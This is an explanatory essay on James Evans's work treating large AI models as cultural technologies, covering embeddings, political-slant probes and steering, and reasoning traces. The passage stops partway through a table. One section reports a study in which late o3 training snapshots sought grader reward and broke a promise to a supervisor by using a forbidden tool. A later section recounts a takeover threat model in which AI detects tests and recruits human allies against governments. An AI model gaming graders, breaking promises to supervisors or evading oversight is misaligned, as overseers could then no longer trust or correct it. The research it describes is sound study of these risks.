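# James Evans on large AI models as cultural and social technologies

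## Who James Evans is and how he measures culture with language models

James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who studies how groups of people think and how they come to share ideas, agree and doubt. He mostly uses very large collections of text and machine-learning models of language. In 2025, he and three coauthors argued in the journal Science that we should think of large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like print or markets, rather than as intelligent agents. He has since argued that intelligence is social, based partly on a study of the text that AI models write while they reason, and has measured how AI affects the range of questions scientists ask. This work builds on a method of measuring culture from text that he and his collaborators developed before ChatGPT existed.

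According to the University of Chicago's *James Evans* page, Evans has a degree in anthropology from Brigham Young University and a 2004 doctorate in sociology from Stanford. He also held a research post at Harvard Business School and started a private high school for arts education. He joined the Chicago faculty the same year he finished his doctorate, and there he directs the Knowledge Lab, a research group, and founded the programme in computational social science. He is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, whose *James Evans* page describes his subject as "how collectives think and what they know".

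Evans also does research at Google, on its Paradigms of Intelligence team, and some of his papers come from that post. The magazine Noema's *James Evans* page lists Google among his affiliations in 2026. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) gives Chicago and Google addresses for him and acknowledges a Google grant. Google builds and sells the kind of model he writes about, which is relevant when he makes broad claims about what AI is. This doesn't make his results wrong, and other researchers can rerun the 2025 study because it uses open models and public code.

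### Text as a record of how groups think

Evans's approach is founded on the idea that a large body of text records more than its authors meant to put there. In *Metaknowledge*, Evans and Foster (2011) applied this idea to science. Metaknowledge is knowledge about knowledge. Researchers gain it by treating published papers as data and inferring the beliefs, preferences, tools and strategies of the scientists who wrote them. Suppose a hundred papers support a claim, but all of them come from one circle of coauthors using one instrument. Each paper may look sound, but together they support the claim less strongly than a hundred independent papers would. Only someone looking at the whole literature would notice. Evans and Foster hoped that such analysis would show scientists which areas to re-examine, which claims to treat as less certain and which research paths nobody had tried.

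In *Machine translation*, Evans and Aceves (2016) extended the programme from science to social life in general, since people now leave text behind in messages, transactions, social media and digitized libraries. They distinguished supervised methods, in which the analyst brings an existing theory and labelled examples, from unsupervised methods, in which an algorithm finds regularities nobody had specified, which the theorist then has to explain. Word embeddings, which became Evans's main tool for studying culture, are unsupervised.

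### The geometry of culture

An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, which are its coordinates in a space. The widely used algorithm word2vec moves a small window over the text and trains a simple neural network to predict each word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together in the space. "Doctor" and "lawyer" can be close even if no sentence contains both, because both appear alongside words like "work" and "office".

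Directions in the space carry meaning too. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built on a well-known word2vec result. If you subtract the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and add those for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a step along a gender axis. In an embedding of Google News text, Kozlowski and his coauthors started at "hockey", took a step from poverty to affluence, and landed near "lacrosse".

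To get a sturdier axis they averaged many such differences. For a set $P$ of opposed word pairs, the axis is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} (\mathbf{p}_1 - \mathbf{p}_2)$$

and a word's score is the cosine of the angle between the word and the axis. The score runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

Here is a made-up example in two dimensions, where the real embeddings have 300. Put "rich" at (0.28, 0.96) and "poor" at (−0.96, 0.28). Subtracting gives (1.24, 0.68). Put "affluent" at (0, 1) and "destitute" at (−1, 0), which gives (1, 1). The average of the two differences is (1.12, 0.84). Dividing by its length, 1.4, leaves a class axis of (0.8, 0.6). Now score three sports by multiplying coordinates and adding:

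| Word | Position | Calculation | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| golf | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.768 − 0.168 | 0.60 |
| baseball | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.480 − 0.480 | 0 |
| boxing | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.224 − 0.576 | −0.35 |

The three sports are close together in the space because people write about them in similar ways, but the axis still separates them. The real embedding gave the same order, with golf on the rich side, baseball near zero and boxing on the poor side.

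Evans and his coauthors checked twice whether these scores match what people think. In 2016 and 2017 they asked 398 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 59 items such as steak, jazz and various first names on scales of class, gender and race. Scores from the embedding of digitized books, which they used for their historical analysis, correlated with the survey at 0.76 for gender, 0.53 for class and only 0.27 for race. Embeddings of news and web text did better on gender, at about 0.9, but hardly better on class. The second check used ratings that 30 college students gave in the 1950s to several hundred common words on 20 scales, such as kind–cruel and hard–soft. Scores from an embedding of 1950s books correlated positively with the students' ratings on all 20 scales, and above 0.60 on six of them.

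This is good evidence that the method picks up shared associations, though it is weaker for class than for gender. A correlation of 0.53 leaves more than two thirds of the variation in people's class ratings unexplained. Some of that variation is probably noise in the survey, and some arises because people were asked about "working class" and "upper class", while the text analysis measured wealth. The authors dropped race from the historical analysis, which seems right given the numbers.

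The method measures associations, which can conflict with fact. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) give techno as an example in a preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*. Music historians trace its origins partly to Black artists in 1980s Detroit, but both the embedding and the people surveyed placed it toward the white end of the race axis.

To study the history of class, they trained a separate embedding on American books from each decade between 1900 and 1999, and tracked the angles between axes for affluence, education, cultivated taste, status, ownership, morality and gender. Most of the angles barely changed over the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close to one another. Being an owner rather than a worker was nearly unrelated to those three, though it was slightly associated with immorality. Affluence was associated more with women than with men, contrary to what a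 sociologist would expect from men's earnings. Early in the century, the nouns with the highest affluence scores included "perfume" and "jewels".

Education was the exception. In 1900 it was only weakly associated with affluence, and cultivated taste accounted for that association. Among words equally associated with cultivated taste, those more associated with education scored slightly lower on affluence. By the 1990s education was more strongly associated with affluence than any other axis was, and the association held after controlling for cultivated taste.

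Individual words shifted considerably within this stable frame. Scores from neighbouring decades mostly correlated above 0.9, but those from the 1900s and the 1990s correlated only at 0.6 to 0.7. On the employer side, "earl" and "bishop" gave way to "speculator" and "mogul". Other shifts had no obvious explanation. "Patient" became a strong marker of the employee, and the authors warn against inventing a story to explain it. They also limit their claims to a "literary public", since poor and marginalized people seldom had their words published in the books that Google scanned.

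### From embeddings to language models

Word2vec gives each word one fixed position, whereas a large language model (LLM), as it predicts text, computes new numbers for each word based on its context. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a human-written text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. After this is repeated over a large share of the text people have put into digital form, the model can continue almost any text well. A senator from Vermont and a senator from Texas continue the same sentence differently, so the model predicts better if it represents who is speaking.

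After this training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This adds the raters' tastes to what the model learned from the text. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with RLHF best match the opinions of liberal, well-off and well-educated people, and that telling a model to speak for a neglected group doesn't fully correct this.

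A reasoning model is trained with another kind of reinforcement learning. It writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a program can check in mathematics or coding. Typically nobody rates the steps, so they take whatever form helped the model reach correct answers.

### Political perspective as a direction

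If an LLM represents who is speaking, the axis method should work inside it. Kim and colleagues tested this with American politics. An LLM processes text in layers, each with a few dozen components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Each head outputs a list of numbers called its activation. The researchers prompted three small open models to begin a statement by the president and by each member of the 116th Congress, 552 politicians in all. They recorded the activations and fitted a linear probe to each head. The probe is a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = \theta^\top x$, where $x$ is the activation and the researchers chose the weights $\theta$ to predict the politician's position from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The true positions came from DW-NOMINATE, a standard score that political scientists compute from votes in Congress.

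They fitted the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, the best head's ranking of the unseen politicians had a correlation of about 0.85 with their actual scores. The correlation fell to about 0.15 when they shuffled the scores at random. More flexible, curved probes did no better overall, which is evidence that the model encodes ideology along a straight line.

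The models' training text probably included these DW-NOMINATE scores, so a probe might be reading out a memorized number attached to a name. The paper's best evidence against this is a transfer test. Without changing the probes, the researchers prompted the models to write as 400 American news outlets and compared the probes' readings with ratings of each outlet's slant by politically balanced panels. The correlations were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72. News outlets don't vote in Congress and have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes must have found something more general than memorized scores.

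They then tried to move the models along the line. While a model wrote, they shifted the activations of the most predictive heads,

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{\sigma}\,\hat{\theta}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the usual spread of the activation and $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the push. Over 1,134 short essays on nine issues, positive values made the text more conservative and negative values more liberal. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the essays, after its grades on a sample had agreed closely with those of ten human raters. The correlation between push and slant reached 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models, so the steering was real but loose. It worked best on immigration and abortion. Pushes beyond 30 in either direction produced incoherent text.

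The models had about seven billion parameters each, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and the authors note that American politics is unusually close to one-dimensional. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues object that a single axis can conflate distinct political concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead. Steering has also worked in other research. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a similar technique to shift models' political stances in several languages.

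A further complication comes from *Persona Perspectives*, a Knowledge Lab paper in which Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) rebuilt the axes of *The Geometry of Culture* inside eight LLMs with up to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. In their main model, with no such instruction, there was almost no correlation (0.02) between a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis and its position on the good–bad axis. Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). The researchers also trained word2vec embeddings, an older method, on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those two embeddings correlated with the differences between the two personas at 0.64 on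 average.

So a single LLM holds several communities' maps and the prompt selects among them, whereas the 2019 method needed a separate embedding for each community. This supports Evans's view of LLMs as records of culture. It also casts doubt on the 2025 paper's suggestion that fixed probes could monitor a model's slant as it writes. Kozlowski and colleagues fitted probes for truth and morality on a model with no persona. When they then gave the model a persona, the probes' readings on controversial statements shifted toward the persona's politics. The ideology probes may be less affected, since researchers fitted them on politicians of both parties, but a probe that works in one setting still needs to be checked in the next.

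### Language models as stand-ins for people

Kozlowski and Evans (2025) explain in *Simulating Subjects* how sociologists might interview simulated people, such as a liberal or a conservative produced by a prompt. LLMs learn the perspectives and styles of many groups from online text, so researchers could use them to simulate culturally specific people and the interactions between them. The most ambitious version simulates people from the past, whom no survey can reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) credits this idea to Kozlowski and Evans, among others.

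Kozlowski and Evans name six weaknesses in using language models to simulate people. Bias means that a model favours some groups' views, and uniformity means that its simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Atemporality means that the model has no definite present, since its training text comes from many dates. Disembodiment means that it has no body and lacks what people learn through one. "Linguistic cultures" refers to the model's dependence on what cultures put into language, since some put in more than others. "Alien intelligence" refers to abilities and errors that don't follow a human pattern. To address these weaknesses, Kozlowski and Evans propose continuing to validate simulations against data from human subjects as the models change.

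Critics doubt that this kind of validation is enough. *Validating language models as study participants*, an essay on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that a model can predict human answers with very little overall bias and still ruin a study if its small errors correlate with the variable being studied. For example, if the model's answers are slightly too high for older respondents and slightly too low for younger ones, the average can look fine while the estimated effect of age is wrong. Success on one set of questions also doesn't guarantee success on a related set. The essay recommends calibration, in which researchers also put some of the questions to real people and use the difference between the human and model answers to correct the estimates. This is sensible for studies of living people, but it does little for simulated people from 1900, who are simulated precisely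 because human answers from that time are mostly missing.

In Evans's other paper on the subject, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis, Liu and colleagues, including Kozlowski, make weaker claims. They concede that results so far have been limited and that few social scientists have adopted the method. The lay summary lists diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling the user what the user seems to want), alienness and generalization as the obstacles, and they think all five are tractable. For now they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a researcher can test a questionnaire or look for a promising hypothesis before paying for human participants.

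## The argument that large models are technologies and not agents

Evans's measurements treat a language model as a record of what many people have written. In March 2025 he signed a broader claim about what such a model is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argued in Science that we should not think of large models "primarily as intelligent agents". By large models they mean AI models trained on very large amounts of human-made text, images or other material. The four authors, who contributed equally, are Henry Farrell, a political scientist; Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn; Cosma Shalizi, a statistician; and Evans. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

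1. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, pass on what people know. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, coordinate many people by compressing what they know into lossy representations, which are useful summaries that discard detail for good.
2. Large models do both.
3. Intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and set new goals. Large models don't.
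4. Adding data and computing power won't turn large models into agents.
5. So the history of print, markets and bureaucracy is a better guide to their effects than speculation about superintelligence.

The standard example of a lossy representation is a price, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described it. Suppose frost ruins part of the coffee crop. The price rises, and a café owner on another continent buys less without hearing about the frost. She has the information she needs, but she can't tell from the price that there was a frost. A summary can also leave out important information. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the growing problems in housing.

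A large model compresses text similarly, and it also lets people rework what it has compressed, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. In the article's example, a job applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter and gets one with the usual opening, a paragraph matching experience to the job and a polite close. The model can produce this because thousands of earlier applicants wrote such letters, millions of people wrote letters of other kinds, and paid raters judged the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the applicant is really dealing with all these people through a machine. This summary loses information too, since the applicant doesn't learn who those people were or whether their letters got them the job.

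If many applicants use the same model, their letters may become more alike. Large models are most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, so they could worsen the homogenization that the sociologist Max Weber feared from bureaucracy. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had hoped that markets would instead expose people to other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues leave open which effect large models will have, and suggest that several models with different perspectives could debate one another, an idea Evans took much further in 2026.

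Evans and his coauthors also consider who gains from large models. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side profits when the other sells cheaply. The few companies that own the large models are well placed to take the benefits of other people's writing. Evans and his coauthors predict that power will shift toward those who can deploy the technology and away from those who supply its data or have it used on them. Earlier societies limited the harms of print with libel law and peer review, and those of finance with deposit insurance, but only after sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries.

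The article grants that an artificial system could in principle have the capacities of an agent, and mentions robotics as a field trying to build such systems. But it claims that in 2025 all such systems were very far from human capacities, and that large models were not among them. The argument is therefore partly a forecast, and we can check it against what has happened since.

### What each author adds

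The idea of large models as cultural technologies comes from Gopnik. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, traces it to a paper Gopnik wrote with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, which contrasts imitation with innovation. A child with a new toy shakes it, presses it and works out which part makes the noise. An LLM has only the text that people wrote after doing their own experiments. It can pass on what they found, but it doesn't act on the physical world and learn from the result, and so, Gopnik and her coauthors argue, it does worse than children at discovering new causes. Gopnik again contrasted children with AI in her essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (July 2026).

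Shalizi makes a more technical and more sweeping argument in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), where he describes an LLM as a probability model of sequences of symbols. In his terms, the output is a sample from $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of continuations $y$ given the prompt $x$. Few prompts have appeared before word for word, so the model also has to smooth, which means treating contexts that look different as similar and borrowing from one to continue another. If you tell the model to be an agent, Shalizi says, you get the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. He denies that LLMs reason or plan, or that they have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He thinks worrying about them running out of control makes as much sense as worrying about a library's card catalogue going feral.

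The Science article doesn't go as far as the thermostat remark, and Shalizi asks readers not to blame his coauthors for his post. According to Farrell, Evans contributed the idea that these models make hidden parts of culture visible, so that people can explore them. The article presents this idea as a proposal to use large models as maps, which might reveal connections that no single person could see. On the University of Chicago's *Are we making AI too human* podcast, Evans also complains that the field has modeled intelligence on humans from the start. This differs from Shalizi's complaint, because someone can want AI to be less human and still accept that it is intelligent.

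In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument without Gopnik and Evans in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They propose studying which information a system discards and who gains from the loss. Their example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers trade without inspecting every load, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar grievances about summaries that are even harder to describe.

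They also think talk of superintelligence has already done damage. Farrell (2026) writes in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that speculation about artificial general intelligence helped inspire Elon Musk's project to cut back the federal bureaucracy. If you believe that officials exist only to carry out the leader's programme, and that a machine will soon do this better, firing them looks sensible. Farrell and Shalizi concede that the project had many other causes.

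### Training for success

Shalizi's description fits a model that has only learned to predict text. Such training chooses the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to maximize

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the log probability of each token in human text given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning maximizes something else, the average reward of the model's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

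Suppose that only 10% of the solutions people have written to some type of problem are correct. A perfect imitator would also be correct 10% of the time. Now give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model $p_0$. The best the model can then do is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

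With $\beta = 0.25$, each correct answer becomes $e^4 \approx 55$ times more likely relative to the wrong ones, and the model is correct about 86% of the time. With a weaker penalty, its accuracy gets closer to 100%. The resulting text is no longer typical of what people write.

Shalizi anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he says that developers can deliberately "tilt" a model away from its training text, that learning from human feedback already aims at this to some extent, and that the possibilities are huge. The formula above is such a tilt, so he can say that a model trained this way is still a conditional probability distribution. That's true, but it doesn't settle whether the model has goals. Engineers also describe a chess program or a robot's controller as a probability distribution over actions given observations. The description fits systems with or without goals, so we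 need some other way to tell them apart.

One way to test whether a model has a goal is to change what that goal would require and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, ran a test like this on snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had learned to seek high scores from its grader, the program that scores its outputs during training.

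They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on a large set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and to complete a coding task that was hard to finish without it. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

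| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. It became honest mainly when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers tried to rule out imitation by writing documents that described what each party wanted but left out any account of AI models acting on it. They also ran a more mundane test on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences among the other three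 changed little. The growth was clear on some evaluations, but smaller and mixed on two of the four main ones.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs don't have goals even in a thermostat's sense. They are weaker evidence against the Science article, which says an agent must set new goals, because the o3 snapshots had picked up a goal from their training. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as something a model does on a given kind of task, rather than a trait it either has or lacks. They studied snapshots without safety training, so their numbers can't be applied to the o3 that people used.

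Farrell's 2025 essay describes another reading, from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who treat everything a chatbot does as role play. In their view, the training text supplies a huge range of characters, the conversation narrows down which one the model plays, and there is no true self behind them. Perhaps reinforcement learning trained o3 to play a character who wants high marks. But this character has a file-editing tool, so if it breaks a promise by editing a file, the file really changes.

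### Agents that write software and prove theorems

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent is a large model connected to tools and run in a loop. It reads the files, changes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Within the computer, it perceives, acts and revises its picture of what is wrong. Those revisions are mostly kept in the text of the session, and the model's weights don't change. A person usually sets the overall goal, but the agent chooses the intermediate steps.

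Farrell and colleagues have a partial reply, since they wrote that even the newest models regularly start from a dialogue with a human user. They could also defend their claim about scaling by pointing out that developers got here by adding reinforcement learning and tools, not through more data and computing power alone. That is a fair reading of their wording, but it does little to help their argument, because the additions worked on the same kind of model, and within about a year and a half of the article telling readers to stop thinking about agents.

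A recent result in mathematics is a stronger challenge to the contrast between imitation and innovation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. The Science article had proposed using models to find connections across human knowledge. This result comes close to that, which supports the strand of the article that Farrell credits to Evans.

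The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as making connections. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving a whole class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. OpenAI released its AI's proof in October 2026 as one of 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper horribly written. She said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that a few random checks will expose a wrong one. The AI used none of the well-known codes for this purpose.

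Another of the 372 results answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected, so a model that only averaged expert opinion would have got it wrong. More results followed after October. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that Anthropic followed its proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of algebraic computation, and that OpenAI released its own proof of the conjecture later the same day.

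Replying that all this recombines what people wrote doesn't tell us what the models can't do, if recombination can produce a code that the experts had never thought of. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, makes fun of the reply by joking that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

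Gopnik could better answer that her argument concerns the physical world, where you have to act to find out what causes what. In mathematics, a program can check proofs, so a model can try, fail and improve without any contact with the physical world. Her claim about children and new causes may well still hold despite the proofs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson accuses sceptics of changing their criteria each time AI does something new, but Gopnik's argument was limited to the physical world from the beginning. The proofs do refute the broader idea that large models only transmit what people already know.

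### Corporations and takeovers

Even if large models are social technologies, they could also be agents. A corporation is both. It coordinates thousands of people through budgets, prices and job titles, and it watches its market, revises its plans and adopts new goals, often long after its founders have died. Farrell and colleagues cite the fact that companies can have legal personhood as an example of our habit of treating large systems as if they were agents. But that habit is often useful with companies, because you can predict much of what a company will do by asking what would make it money.

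The natural reply is that a corporation acts only through its employees, who are already agents. This is a real difference from a chatbot in 2025, but it shrinks once software agents do some of the employees' work. Calling something a social technology also doesn't make it safe, and Farrell and Shalizi don't suggest that it does. They write that markets and bureaucracies regularly look monstrous to the people they harm. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a forerunner of the Science article, likewise treats fear of an AI Singularity as a new form of an old worry about such systems.

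Paul Christiano thinks the worry is new. He helped invent RLHF, founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a takeover, as he describes it, AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and even an American president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

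For his case, it would be enough that a capable system people have come to rely on acquired a goal in training. The system wouldn't need a mind like ours or goals it invented itself. Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. He adds that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and play governments, companies and the public off against one another. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether an AI was out of control or a government was abusing its power.

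Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, and nobody can derive a figure like 10% from the o3 experiment, but his warning goes against the interests of the company whose nonprofit he helps oversee. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026), Gibbs quotes his statement that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two months earlier, Farrell had dismissed this kind of forecasting as "bong-hit P(d00m)ing" and blamed misleading metaphors for much of the public debate. His complaint doesn't address an argument that rests on trained goals and unreliable tests, though it may be fair to some of the commentary. The Science article said we might debate how to deal with agent-like systems if they emerged, and that debate was due by the end of 2026.

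The study of bureaucracy stays useful even if large models turn out to be agents, because it is partly the study of agents who game the measures used to judge them. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central government took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. Officials who report what their superiors want to hear are doing something very like what the late o3 snapshot did. This history helps less with Christiano's central fear, because the central government could always dismiss its officials.

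### Who pays for the research

On 6 September 2026, Gopnik, Evans and Farrell published an essay in The New York Times about who will do the research that the Science article called for. Farrell (2026) quotes and summarizes it in *How should social science think about AI?* The essay starts with the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that the social sciences grew out of the upheavals of the nineteenth century. People feared that machines were wrecking society, and they wanted reliable information about how others were living. In London the journalist Henry Mayhew counted the hundreds who made a living by gathering bones, rags and cigar ends from the street. Economics, sociology and political science later studied such questions more rigorously, and gave governments and voters a better idea of what they could do.

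The three authors think AI calls for a similar effort, but that funding is moving in the wrong direction. The Trump administration has slashed federal funding for the social and behavioural sciences, while private funding for some AI-related work has soared. Many social scientists have left universities for AI firms, which are in effect building their own social science programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic are also promising large sums for outside research on the move to an AI economy. The essay grants that some people at these firms are public-spirited but says the firms are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". It calls for social science that starts from the public interest and is funded independently of the firms.

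This argument holds whether or not large models are agents, because the firms would still be paying for the study of their own products. Evans has a research post at Google, so he is an example of the ties it describes. Speaking for himself, Farrell goes further. He suspects that some of the labs' money is meant to make an unpopular build-out of AI more acceptable, and says he doesn't know whether Evans or Gopnik would agree.

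## Intelligence as social and plural

The Science article suggested that several models with different perspectives could debate one another. In January 2026, Evans and four colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) that something like this already happens inside a single model. They found that reasoning traces often read like a conversation among people who disagree, which they call a society of thought, and they argue that the conversation helps the models get the right answer. Evans's later claims about the future of AI rely heavily on this study.

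### Counting voices in a reasoning trace

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Two of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, were built from the same base models as the reasoning models, so they make a fair comparison. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in the traces: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

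The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart in the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once. The figures adjust for the problem and for trace length, since longer traces tend to contain more of each behaviour.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +35 | +46 |
| Shift of perspective | +21 | +38 |
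| Conflict | not in the main text | +29 |
| Reconciliation | +19 | +34 |

On a hard chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself about which molecule it was dealing with and questioned its own suggestions. DeepSeek-V3 did neither and wrongly concluded that "8 is a reasonable estimate". When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven perspectives in the trace. One perspective kept proposing new versions, and another objected to the word "deep-seated" because the original didn't contain it.

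The judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, best for conflict (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and worst for questions (0.63). Kim and colleagues also gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86, and it assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, and nobody checked whether the judge would find only one person in the notes of somebody thinking alone.

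It might well find more, because the researchers' definition of conflict covers remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", which a student would write on noticing a mistake in her own arithmetic.

### Is it debate or self-correction?

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the conversational style helps, since counting alone can't show that. They used an eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!"; about two thirds of its activations occur in conversation. As in the study of political slant, they pushed the model's activations along the feature's direction while it wrote.

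The model was playing Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% with the surprise feature turned up. All four conversational behaviours also became more common.

That is a large effect from one feature, but I doubt that conversation in general explains it. As a control, Kim and colleagues compared 300 randomly chosen conversational features with 300 non-conversational ones, and the conversational features did better by only about 4 percentage points. So most of the gain seems to come from something particular to surprise. It is natural to write "Oh!" just before catching a mistake, and with the feature turned up the model checked its result against the target nearly six more times per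 puzzle. Turning the feature down made the traces less conversational, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%.

A statistical analysis of the steering test points the other way. Only about a fifth of the gain came through checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits. The rest could come from the clash of perspectives or from some other, unmeasured effect of the feature.

The training experiments used even smaller models, with three billion parameters. Kim and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train one of them, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common although the reward did not depend on them, and by step 120 the model was writing "we" and "Again no luck". Reconciliation hardly increased. The model replaces one failed idea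 with another, which looks more like trial and error than like a debate in which people learn from one another.

They then tested whether starting with examples of dialogue speeds up this training. A larger model wrote correct solutions to the same 600 puzzles in two formats, as a conversation among two to four characters and as a monologue. They trained the small models on one set or the other before reinforcement learning.

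| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

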